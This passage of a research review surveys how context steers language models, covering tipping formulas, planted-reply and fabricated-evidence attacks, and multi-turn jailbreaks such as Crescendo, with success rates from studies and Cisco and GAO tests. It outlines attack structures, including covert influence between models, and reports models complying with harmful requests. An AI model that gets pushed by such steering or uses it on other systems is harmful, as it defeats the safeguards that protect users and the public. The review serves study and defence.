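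A simplified version of the argument starts from the way attention works. Suppose the model has already written n desirable sentences and its current state resembles B. Attention weights each item by the exponential of its score, so the earlier conversation gets weight exp(B·C) and each sentence gets exp(B·B). The conversation then pulls towards D with a strength of exp(B·C) × C·(D − B), where a negative number means a pull towards B. Each new sentence adds exp(B·B) × B·(D − B). The switch comes when the total reaches zero, and solving for n gives the published formula:

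n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

If C·(D − B) is positive, the conversation already favours the undesirable answer, so the model gives it immediately. If C·(D − B) is negative but B·(D − B) is positive, the model first gives about n* acceptable sentences, then switches to undesirable ones. If both are negative, the model never switches.

To illustrate the second case with made-up numbers, let C·B be 2, C·D be 1, B·B be 1 and B·D be 1.5. The conversation contributes −7.4, and each acceptable sentence contributes about +1.4. The total reaches zero after 5.4 sentences, so the sixth would make it positive. In a longer exchange, the calculation starts again at each turn with an updated C.

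Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, place the whole mechanism in "a single effective attention head", a drastic simplification of a model with many layers and attention heads. As a check, they ran the calculation in one artificial transformer layer with its usual extra components. The formula predicted a switch at step four, but in 40 of 50 runs it came at step five.

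The test on real models was narrower than the news reports suggest. Johnson and Huo asked seven models three loaded questions, such as "Are vaccines dangerous?" The formula had to predict whether the undesirable answer would come immediately or later, but not the exact sentence at which the switch would happen. It was right in 19 of the 21 cases, or 18 of 19 when two cases close to the boundary are left out. The researchers calculated each prediction after the model had produced the first token of its answer. They compared the result with a coin toss, which is a weak baseline if most of the cases fell into one class, since always guessing that class would also have scored well.

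The models are a bigger limitation. They were GPT-2 and similar systems with at most 12 billion parameters, and without chat or safety training they had no assigned role to depart from. Johnson and Huo matched general features of the formula to another organisation's published rates of harmful responses from commercial chatbots. The method also has trouble with the word "not", because "The Earth is flat" and its negation share most of their words and have similar vectors. This caused both errors in a separate check of 18 answers. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) proposes the same kind of formula for models that run on phones without an internet connection, where this confusion could matter a great deal.

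### Where the two formulas disagree

The Bayesian model and the tipping formula both describe a competition between two options, with a threshold at which one overtakes the other. Bigelow and colleagues have to estimate four numbers from a model's behaviour before making predictions. Johnson and Huo take their inputs from the model's internal state and do no fitting, so their formula is less likely to be right by accident. But someone has to write the sample phrases first, which means deciding in advance what counts as undesirable.

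The tipping formula and the Bayesian account differ most clearly on the effect of acceptable replies. In the formula's second case, acceptable sentences can cause the switch, because a long vector D may have a larger dot product with B than B has with itself. For a Bayesian reader, each reply that really is typical of the desirable kind should, on average, increase confidence in that kind. The average gain in log-odds is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of text, the same measure that Dongre and colleagues used for drift, and it cannot be negative. A Bayesian reader would therefore drift towards the undesirable kind only if the supposedly good replies were already a little more typical of it, as the tutor's small concessions arguably were.

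Johnson and Huo also looked for their pattern in 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. A reply was much more likely to be undesirable if a larger share of the earlier conversation had been undesirable, while the conversation's length made no detectable difference. This supports the general idea that content accumulates, but it doesn't show which formula is right, because the analysis used only message labels, not the vectors, and the Bayesian model predicts the same result. Some of the link may also come from the users, since people in serious distress tend to write about it throughout a conversation.

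### Whether a good fit shows that models hold beliefs

The S-shaped curve is weaker evidence for inference than it looks. A language model scores each possible next token and uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are therefore the difference between their scores. Anything that raises this difference steadily will produce an S-shaped curve, whether or not the model is weighing hypotheses. Bigelow and colleagues' equation has the same form as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that requires no assumptions about beliefs.

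Other equations fit about as well. In their artificial setting, Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian curve with two power laws and a logistic curve. When they fitted each to all the data, the average errors ranged only from 0.0268 for the logistic curve to 0.0279 for the Bayesian one. When they fitted each to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve did best, with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the better power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve.

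The fitted priors from the same experiment are more convincing evidence for the Bayesian account. The researchers had drawn the training text equally from the five sources, so if the account is correct, the fit should show that the models began by treating all five as about equally likely. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which there would be no reason to expect if the curve merely happened to have the right shape. For these small models, at least, "prior" seems to refer to something real about what they learned, though it needn't involve anything like a human conviction.

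The account explains accidental drift in ordinary conversations less well. If every message were evidence against the original role, the odds of leaving that role should keep rising, yet Dongre and colleagues found that divergence fluctuated rather than rising steadily. Mixed evidence would explain this, since a customer's messages usually contain plenty that fits the original role. But nobody has measured the likelihood ratios in such a conversation, so this explanation is untested.

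The Bayesian account also doesn't easily explain why, in Laban and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored lower when a problem's details were restated at the end of a conversation than when they were given in a fresh one. Both versions should have contained everything needed to infer the task. The model might have inferred from its earlier wrong answers that the assistant in this conversation makes mistakes, and continued in character, but a Bayesian account with enough freedom to choose its hypotheses can explain almost any reply after the fact. Entrainment is a simpler explanation, since the wrong answers were still in the context and made their own words more likely.

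## Steering with text that gives no instruction

Text can change a model's answer without telling the model to do anything. A wrong answer left in a conversation can make the next answer worse, and invented evidence, a specialist subject or slightly odd wording can also change what the model says. Attackers use some of these on purpose, and others occur in ordinary work.

### When the context should change an answer

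Context that contains no instruction should often still change a model's answer, because it can provide relevant evidence. For example, if a user who complains of tiredness pastes in a blood test showing low iron, the model should change its advice.

A tester can check whether a text is informing a model or steering it by keeping the text but removing its value as evidence. Suppose the tester adds, truthfully, that the blood test belongs to another patient. If the model was treating the result as evidence, it should return to the advice it gave before it saw the result. If its advice still leans towards iron, the text is steering it. A model that ignored every document would also pass this check, so the tester needs to confirm that the patient's own result changes the advice.

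### Replies the model never wrote

In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) primed eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by planting invented replies in the conversation history. A separate model without safety restrictions reworded a harmful request to sound milder and wrote a mildly harmful reply to it. The researchers put both into the history as if the exchange had already happened, then asked the target model to add to the reply. The final message is a request, but the planted reply contains no instruction. Leaving out parts of the exchange gives an idea of how much each part contributes.

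| What the target model received | Share of requests on which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| Milder request, planted reply and follow-up | 79% |
| Planted reply and follow-up only | 76% |
| The whole exchange as one user message | 75% |
| Milder request only | 49% |
| A bare agreement to help in place of the planted reply | 41% |

The requests came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and an attack counted as a success only if the judge, GPT-4o, gave the answer its highest harm score. The figures are averages over the eight models, with one planted exchange per request. With up to three planted exchanges, the success rate rose to 95%, partly because the attacker had more chances.

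The model's apparent past agreement seems to have little effect by itself. A sentence in which the assistant agreed to help, with no content after it, was less effective than sending the milder request with no history. Perhaps developers have trained models against this well-known trick. A reply with real content was far more effective, but the exact size of its effect is uncertain because Miao and colleagues removed the follow-up message along with the reply. GPT-4o's answers shared few phrases with the planted replies, so contextual entrainment is probably not the main cause.

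Many-shot jailbreaking worked on only 7% of requests against the same models, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain the result either. Miao and colleagues suggest that a long list of openly harmful examples is more likely to trigger a refusal than one mild reply.

It also made little difference whether the planted reply appeared as the model's own turn or as part of the user's message. Format mattered much more in *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated search to write simulated dialogues that end in a harmful request. On average, the four open models tested gave nearly complete harmful instructions, or worse, in 37.5% of cases when sent only the final request, 73.5% when the whole dialogue was pasted into one message, and 97.5% when it was laid out as alternating turns. Responses received the judge's top score in 9%, 29% and 90%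 of cases, respectively.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the dialogue format itself accounts for much of the effect, because a refusal would be inconsistent with what the model has apparently already accepted. But their search made up to 100 attempts per request to find dialogues that worked as dialogues on that particular model, so almost any change to the selected text would make it less effective. Miao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they did not adapt their exchanges to the target model. Putting those exchanges into one message reduced their success by only 4 percentage points, compared with 61 at the top score in Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' study.

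OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the four models, complied with 48% of the requests sent alone but with none of the original HarmBench requests, presumably because the search had already reworded the final message.

Some models resist planted dialogues much better than others. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 dialogues that had received the top score against gpt-oss-120b and replayed them unchanged on commercial models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash produced nearly complete harmful instructions or worse 70% of the time, compared with 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer's training methods probably affect this resistance more than model size does.

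None of this influence gives the model a good reason to change its behavior. Even if the model really had given the earlier harmful reply, that wouldn't justify giving another.

### Invented evidence

Evidence is a harder case because it is supposed to change answers. In *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 729 misleading claims, including medical misinformation and stereotypes about age and religion. A small model rewrote each claim as a confident paragraph with made-up statistics and studies. The researchers put the paragraph in the target model's context, then asked one question directly about the claim and one practical question that the claim might affect. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how strongly it supported the claim. On a sample of 30 answers, its ratings closely matched those of 20 human participants.

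GPT-4o's answers scored an average of 1.9 without the planted paragraph and 7.5 with it. Scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 rose by about as much, and the paragraph affected answers to practical questions about as much as answers to direct ones. In one case, a user asked how to choose between a man and a woman for a senior job handling crises, both with glowing references. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose context included a paragraph of invented research on women's timidity, cited further studies of the same kind and leaned towards the man.

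However, the full attack includes a template with instructions to adopt the paragraph's view whenever a question touches on its subject and to answer normally otherwise. When the researchers supplied the paragraph without the template, the effect was weaker because models tended to quote the paragraph as a source instead of adopting its view. The average of 7.5 therefore overstates the effect of invented evidence alone.

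The effect still depends on the evidence. Yang and colleagues kept the template but replaced the paragraph of invented research with a short supporting statement of the kind used in an earlier attack. On gender stereotypes, the short statement raised the average rating only from 1.5 to 2.3, while the invented research raised it to 7.8. On claims about brands, the short statement did nearly as well, with an average rating of 8.2 against 9.0 for the research. So invented research seems to help most with claims that safety training would otherwise lead the model to reject.

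Newer models can also be steered. GPT-5.4's answers scored 8 or more for 23 of 33 claims, and for 27 when a specially trained model wrote the paragraphs. Most of the protection came from a separate classifier that blocked some inputs before GPT-5.4 could answer them. GPT-5.4 flagged 93% of GPT-4o's steered answers as unsafe when asked to judge them, but it did not apply the same standard when writing its own answers.

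If the studies had been real, the models would often have been right to move towards their conclusions. A model that sees only its context cannot look up a citation, so part of the failure is misplaced trust. But warning the models about manipulated context did not help when the warning came with the question, and helped only slightly when it was in the system prompt. This suggests that some of the influence is steering, although a better test would be to tell the model that these particular studies do not exist.

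### One bad passage among many

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, use the term "context conditioning" for models' heightened sensitivity to small amounts of new material in the context. A small amount of bad material can do a surprising amount of damage, but they also see a benefit, since a few well-chosen passages can quickly make a model's answers more trustworthy.

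A year earlier, several of the same researchers had measured this effect in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They gave models questions along with a mix of relevant passages and inappropriate ones, such as fake news or hate speech. One piece of fake news among twenty accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%. Each additional inappropriate passage lowered quality by less than the one before. The researchers tested the passages in every position in the context, so their placement does not explain the result.

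They describe the pattern with a formula adapted from the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn to associate one thing with another. In simplified form,

change in V = k × (1 − V)

where V is the probability that the model bases its answer on one kind of material, and k sets how strongly each new passage of that kind counts. If k is 0.2, an invented value, and V starts at zero, the first bad passage raises V to 20%, the second to 36% and the third to 49%.

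This curve is steepest at the start, whereas the S-shaped curve in the Bayesian account starts almost flat. Both curves could be accurate, because safety training makes a harmful reply very unlikely at first, but a model has much less reason to discount a news item that comes with the question.

The comparison with animals is looser than the formula suggests. In the original theory, all the stimuli compete for a fixed total of association. Wang and colleagues assume that this total is already used up. The standard theory would then predict no further learning, so they get their curve only by weakening the competition.

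### Specialist subjects

The subject of a conversation can affect a model's refusals, even when nobody makes a false claim. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, showed three models the abstract of a real research paper, discussed it briefly, and then asked one of eight harmful questions from different fields. The models generally gave more harmful answers when the paper came from the same field as the question. The abstract of one paper about jailbreaks weakened refusals on all eight questions.

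Hung and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to associate expert language with legitimate purposes, and that safety research covers every kind of harm. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study used only eight questions and the pattern had some exceptions.

Some of this influence is reasonable. A person discussing a chemistry paper is more likely than most people to have a good reason to ask about toxic compounds. But the paper is weak evidence of that, because anyone can paste in an abstract. Some requests are also too dangerous to grant even to a real chemist.

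Hung and colleagues also built a full attack around safety research. It succeeded on 93–100% of requests against seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures reflect more than the choice of subject, because the attack also reworded each request to fit the academic discussion, tried several versions and kept the most harmful answer. With only one version per attempt, the success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 93% to 54%.

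A test on the small Qwen3-8B separates the effect of rewording the request from that of the discussion before it. When a plainly worded harmful request followed a long academic conversation, the model still attended strongly to the request's sensitive words. That attention fell substantially only when the researchers reworded the request. Context length therefore does not explain the attack's success, and in this model an academic subject does not seem to be enough either.

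### Wrong reasoning

Mistakes in a model's context can steer it even when there is no attacker. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two failed solutions, and told the models to check each draft before writing a new solution. They chose problems that capable open models solved only some of the time, because a draft is most likely to affect the answer on those.

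On the mathematics problems, most of the open models lost about 10–20 percentage points of accuracy. The smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 52% to 17.5% with one failed draft on ten problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing on the same ten, though GPT-5 lost about 6 points on another set.

The new solutions also resembled the wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 8, for example, a wrong draft might be (8 + 3) × 2 + 1 = 23. Trying (8 + 3) × 2 − 1 next changes one operation, while the correct 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) has a different structure. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to it than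 solutions written without one. The drafts therefore affected the structure of the reasoning, beyond the repetition of words that entrainment describes.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments come close to the full test for steering. In one version, they told the models that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it. On most tasks, the models were still substantially less accurate than with no draft, and their puzzle solutions stayed closer to the draft. Correct drafts generally improved performance, so the models were able to use good evidence.

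Recognising the error helped some models more than others. In runs where the model correctly judged the draft to be wrong, two models from Nvidia's Nemotron family recovered most of their original accuracy or even exceeded it, while gpt-oss-20b remained much worse. Selecting these runs should favour good results, which makes gpt-oss-20b's failure more notable. Similarly, models that Wang and colleagues trained to label inappropriate passages often labelled a passage correctly but still let it influence the answer.

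This matters for systems that ask a model to improve its own work. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas taking the most common answer from separate attempts steadily improved accuracy. Contextual drag may also partly explain why, in Laban and colleagues' tests, restating a problem helped less than starting afresh.

### Neutral text with a hidden leaning

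Influence is hardest to notice when it comes from text that looks neutral. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* (Shah, Chooi and colleagues) defines covert influence as a change in one model's behaviour that another model's text causes but that a person could not predict from reading that text.

In one experiment, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, wrote 100 neutral system prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 separately wrote 100 scenarios, each with a choice between two options. For each scenario, a third model checked every prompt three times, and the researchers dropped any prompt it flagged even once as favouring one option. They then added the remaining prompts, one at a time, to Gemma's starting instructions. With the most effective prompt, Gemma chose the option it had disfavoured in 58% of its replies, up from 3%.

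Gemma wrote the prompts without seeing the scenarios, so the prompts contained no evidence about which option was better, and the shift was entirely due to steering. But the researchers picked the most effective prompt after seeing the results, and a typical neutral prompt would have a much smaller effect.

Another experiment used examples instead of system prompts. Shah and colleagues told a model to favour risk in some area, such as sport or finance, while it answered unrelated questions. A monitor told what to look for filtered out answers that revealed this preference. One answer that passed the monitor compared a wildflower to "a spark in a dry field". The researchers then placed 10 or 20 of the remaining answers in the context of Gemini 3 models and asked the models eight open-ended questions.

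For nearly every combination of model and subject, 4.6–11.8% of coherent answers counted as misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or values. After ordinary examples, almost none did. When Gemini 3 Pro was offered one wish, its answer was to remove every layer between its processing and "the raw data of the world". After ordinary examples, its answer was that it was an AI and had no personal feelings.

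Shah and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what a model could do deliberately, because they chose the most influential texts with scoring methods that current models do not appear able to apply unaided while writing. Within a single context, the influence usually worked through framing, word choice and emphasis, so a careful reader who knew how the model's behaviour had changed could often trace the cause afterwards. Influence through training can be harder to see. Models can pick up a preference from further training on strings of numbers, and Ye, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining*, shifted a model's answers by training it on ordinary-looking paragraphs.

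## Gradual escalation toward a refused request

Miao and colleagues had to plant a mildly harmful reply in the conversation history before asking the model to add to it. An attacker with an ordinary chat window can often get the model to write such a reply itself. In gradual escalation, the model has written most of the text that makes a refusal less likely by the time attackers make the request they want answered.

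Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, all at Microsoft, introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

### How one request leads to the next

A Crescendo conversation opens with a general question, the kind a student or a journalist might ask. The attacker then picks something out of the model's answer and asks for more about it, and does the same with the next answer. After a few rounds, the conversation contains much of what the attacker wants, in pieces that the model wrote in response to apparently harmless questions. Finally, the attacker asks the model to do something with those pieces, referring to them with a word like "it" or "that".

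The paper's title, "Great, Now Write an Article About That", is an example of a final request. The same request could end a harmless conversation about beekeeping. Whether it is harmful depends on what "that" refers to, which is text the model has already written.

Checking what users type doesn't help much against Crescendo. Many single-prompt jailbreaks have recognisable wording, so a developer who has seen one can block it with a filter. Crescendo has no fixed wording, because each message has to fit the model's previous reply. This also makes it hard for researchers to turn the attack into a standard list of test questions, so Russinovich and colleagues suggest testing models with an automated attacker instead.

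They also compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door tactic from psychology, which relies on people being more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. The comparison fits the order of the requests but doesn't explain why a language model would behave this way. A common explanation for people is that they start to see themselves as helpful and act accordingly. A model may comply just because its earlier replies read like those of an assistant that goes along with requests.

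The student in the garden problem ended in much the same way, by asking to see "the line" laid out like the tutor's example, though the student was not an attacker.

### The loop of attacker, model and judge

In *SoK*, their 2026 survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that measured attention to system prompts) describe all these attacks as one loop. The attacker has a target T, the forbidden output. In each round t, which is one message and its reply, four things happen. For an attack within a single conversation, they are, slightly simplified:

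message(t) = attacker's choice, given T, history(t−1) and the current strategy

reply(t) = model's output, given history(t−1) and message(t)

history(t) = history(t−1) + message(t) + reply(t)

score(t) = judge's rating of reply(t) against T

The attack succeeds as soon as a reply's score reaches a set threshold, and it fails if none does within N rounds.

The target T appears in the attacker's line and the judge's line, but not in the model's line. The model has only the history and the latest message, and a user with no harmful target could have produced both, as the student with the garden problem may have done.

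The monitor in a company's product also lacks T. Li and colleagues distinguish this monitor from the judge, which researchers use to score an experiment afterwards. A judge with access to T may easily recognise a harmful reply that a monitor would reasonably have let through, so an attack success rate doesn't measure how many attacks a company's monitor could have caught.

The rule for success also gives the attacker another chance in every round, regardless of the order of the messages. Li and colleagues used controlled comparisons to test whether escalation adds anything beyond these extra chances.

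One taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker organises across the rounds. In dialogue escalation, the attacker organises the content of the messages so that it gradually reshapes the conversation. In strategy refinement, the attacker keeps the same goal but revises the plan after seeing how the model responds. In trajectory branching, the attacker runs several conversations and applies what they learn in one to the others. In session splitting, the attacker divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere. One attack can combine several of these methods. Crescendo is mainly dialogue escalation by these definitions, though its automated version also rewrites questions that the model refuses.

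### Three requests about a swear word

Russinovich and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Llama-2-70B, using profanity as a fairly harmless target. They first had the model continue a line of dialogue between two friends, without any request, and measured the probability that it would produce an insult. The probability rose as they added angrier sentences to the story. This is ordinary priming, and a novelist would want it.

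The researchers next took a short Crescendo conversation that had worked. The first request was for a brief history of English swearing, the second for a brief history of one particular swear word, and the third for a paragraph using "it", meaning that word. They then left out or reworded some of the requests.

The researchers measured compliance from only the start of the reply. Llama 2 tended to begin refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers treated the probability of "Sure" as the probability of success.

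| Earlier requests | Request measured | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing | History of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word | Paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| Both histories | Paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| Both histories | Paragraph, with the word named | Under 1% |

The first request was a bland question, but that one exchange raised the probability of compliance from 36.2% to 99.99%. The odds rose from about 0.57:1 to about 10,000:1, a factor of roughly 18,000, though this figure is only approximate because odds are sensitive to rounding when the probability is so close to 100%. In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, each message only doubled the odds. A step in a Crescendo conversation can therefore look small to a person and still have a large effect on the model.

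The last row is more surprising. After writing both histories, the model was almost certain to accept a request for a paragraph using "it", but almost certain to refuse when the request said "the f-word" instead, even though the two requests mean the same thing in that conversation.

The attack needed both the earlier conversation and the vague final request. If the conversation alone had made the model willing to swear, naming the word should have made little difference. The pronoun wasn't enough by itself either, because compliance with the third request was only 17.3% without the first one. The second request mentioned the word without causing a refusal, so the model had presumably learned to refuse requests that both name a swear word and ask for it to be used.

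The experiment matters for implicit steering because the final message doesn't state its aim, and the model infers it from text it wrote itself. A model that decided whether to comply by considering the paragraph it was about to write would treat "it" and "the f-word" alike. Llama 2 evidently relied heavily on the wording of the latest message, which is the one thing an attacker fully controls.

The experiment covers only one model, one subject and one set of wordings. Leaving out the first request probably also changed the model's answer to the second, so the drop to 17.3% could come from the missing request, the missing answer or a change in how the word was used earlier in the conversation. Also, a reply that starts with "Sure" may still avoid swearing, and one that starts with "I" may still comply.

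In a further test, Russinovich and colleagues kept the final request fixed, cut the model's previous answer to its first sentence, and then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The probability of "Sure" generally rose as they restored more of the answer. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still reached 100% when they removed it. Removing other influential sentences gave similar results, so the attack didn't depend on any single sentence.

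The exceptions to the climb came after the model wrote something that recalled the problem with the task, such as a remark that the word is controversial. This fits the account in which a model treats everything in its context as evidence, since such a remark is evidence of a strict assistant. Entrainment alone would explain the climb, because the answer was full of words about swearing, but it doesn't easily explain why a sentence on the same subject would interrupt the climb.

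### How often Crescendo worked in 2024

The researchers first ran the attack by hand on ten tasks, from a profane rant to instructions for making illegal drugs. They tried each task up to four times on each of seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. The attack failed in only one of the 70 combinations of task and model. In two others, Gemini Pro wrote the forbidden text but a filter in Google's chat product caught it, and the attack worked when the researchers used the model without the filter.

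When a model refused, they usually edited the question and sent it again, or started a new chat if the product didn't allow editing. Editing removes the refusal from the history, so the next reply follows a conversation in which the assistant has never refused. This probably helps the attacker a good deal. The results therefore apply most directly to products that let users edit earlier messages.

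The researchers built a program called Crescendomation for larger tests. GPT-4 played the attacker and wrote each question after reading the target's latest reply, for up to ten rounds. If the target refused, the program deleted the question from the target's history and tried another, up to ten times in a run. GPT-4 also judged the replies. It sometimes recognized that a reply fulfilled the task but did not count it as a success because the reply was unsafe. The researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to correct such verdicts, and checked the highest-scoring replies themselves.

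The attack succeeded in an average of 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro, in a test of 50 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench set with ten runs per request. It worked at least once on 98% of the requests for GPT-4 and on all of them for Gemini Pro. The averages show the difference between attacks more clearly, since many-shot jailbreaking worked at least once on 86% of requests for GPT-4 but succeeded in only 37% of runs.

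Russinovich and colleagues describe Crescendo as 29–61% better than competing methods on GPT-4. They calculated those percentages by dividing the difference by Crescendo's own score, an unusual way to measure improvement. Crescendo scored 16 percentage points higher than the best competing method on GPT-4 and 40 points higher on Gemini Pro.

Some of that lead probably came from extra attempts. One run of Crescendo could include ten rounds and ten reworded questions, while a many-shot attack made its request in a single message. The researchers also had to rebuild the many-shot attack with harmful examples from another dataset, so their version may have been weaker than the original.

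Newer models have replaced GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, so the 2024 rates can't be used to judge current systems. The study's lasting contributions are the structure of the attack and the experiment with the swear word.

### Other attacks that build up gradually

In the Contextual Interaction Attack, a language model writes all the questions in advance, and the attacker asks the preliminary ones before making the real request. In the AdvBench tests, this attack succeeded in 35.6% of runs against GPT-4, about 20 percentage points below Crescendo. Adapting to the target model's replies therefore seems to help, though Crescendo's retries may explain part of the gap.

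A 2025 jailbreak named after the foot-in-the-door tactic follows that tactic more literally than Crescendo does. It starts with a mild version of the forbidden request and works through increasingly serious versions. Crescendo usually starts with a general question about the subject and relies more on the model's own replies.

ActorAttack (2024) starts with a person or thing connected to the forbidden subject, such as a historical figure, and builds a chain of questions that leads from there to the target. The early questions are harmless because they are only about that person or thing.

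In Echo Chamber, an attack that the security company NeuralTrust described in 2025, the attacker plants mild suggestions early in the conversation, then asks the model to expand on parts of its own answers so that each reply strengthens the slant of the one before. The attack resembles Crescendo. It differs mainly in its early messages, which are meant to set a tone or an assumption and may hardly mention the harmful subject.

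### Cisco's tests of newer models

Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has published some of the largest recent tests. One covered eight models whose weights are public. According to Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models*, attacks over several messages were up to ten times as effective as single prompts, and their highest success rate was 92.78%, against Mistral's Large-2.

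*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts. Across all 15 models, they also ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would add. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against eight of the models.

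| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Crescendo was the least successful of the five families of multi-turn strategy tested. It worked in 20.04% of attacks across all the models, compared with 29.89% for role-play, the most successful family. Success varied far more by model than by strategy, with a gap of between 80 and 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models within each family. By 2026, some models resisted gradual escalation quite well, while others hardly resisted it at all.

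The table is weaker evidence that conversations are more dangerous than single prompts. The two tests can't have used matching requests, since there were 2,006 single prompts and fewer than 100 conversations per model. All three Amazon models in the study did much worse on the single prompts, which would make little sense if extra turns always helped the attacker. The most convincing comparison is between the two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast, since both were given the same tests. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, though Conley and Chang did not establish why.

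Cisco's success rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. Conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher. The rate also combines attacks that sought help with violence and less serious ones that only tried to make the model reveal its system prompt.

An attacker can succeed more often than the low rates suggest. GPT-5.2 complied in only 24% of Cisco's attacks and Claude Opus 4.5 in only 11%, but both complied with at least 93% of requests in Hung and colleagues' tests, which made several tries at each request, as a determined attacker would.

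Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relayed a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The researchers gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions.

The 88% success rate in the headline matches the highest figure in the May report, 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. That figure covers every kind of request in Cisco's tests, so it is probably not the success rate for questions about biological weapons. Grok is also not among the three chatbots that Constantin names. "Information about biological weapons" can mean anything from history to practical instructions. The story is good evidence that gradual steering still got past the safeguards of leading chatbots in 2026, but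 it doesn't show how often this happened or how dangerous the answers were.

The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) describes similar tests from February 2026, in which researchers posed as lone individuals seeking guidance on dangerous weapons. They only hinted at harmful intent at first and let the conversation develop naturally. GNET concludes that a convincing conversation can often draw out dangerous answers without any technical trick.

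### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released its findings in November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four eventually produced feasible information that could help someone plan an attack on either a crowded place or the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The information wasn't new, but GAO found that the chatbots could assemble it into a workable plan in hours instead of weeks or months.

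At some point, every platform refused a request, removed text or suspended an account, but GAO's investigators got past these safeguards using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO has not published those techniques, so its results can't be counted as evidence that gradual escalation in particular works.

The conversations seem to have been at least adaptive. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), by a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, recounts that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies. When those prompts failed on all four platforms, the investigators improvised follow-up messages based on each chatbot's answers. This matches the general loop of attacker and model, but it doesn't show whether the requests grew more serious step by step. The investigators also used undercover accounts and posed as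 ordinary people with little knowledge of AI, but using a false identity is different from giving the chatbot a false reason for wanting the information.

The tests also can't rank the companies. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) explains that investigators tested each platform once, on one of two randomly assigned scenarios, and that GAO did not disclose which platform gave which result. Investigators got past the safeguards in all four tests, which shows that the safeguards could fail, but four tests are far too few to estimate a useful failure rate. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

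OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies from the tests and, according to Brinsa, judged that only three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO considered the conversation useful for planning an attack. Brinsa takes this as a sign that individual replies can pass while the conversation as a whole fails. That may be right, and gradual escalation would produce this pattern. But the three bad replies could also have contained most of the dangerous material, or OpenAI's policy could allow some things that GAO counted as useful to an attacker.

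## Whether length, persistence or the order of turns does the work

GAO's investigators had hours to work, could try again after a refusal, and chose their messages based on earlier answers. Their success doesn't show which of these advantages mattered. Most multi-turn attacks have the same problem, because a conversation that builds up to a request is also longer than a single prompt and gives the model more chances to fail.

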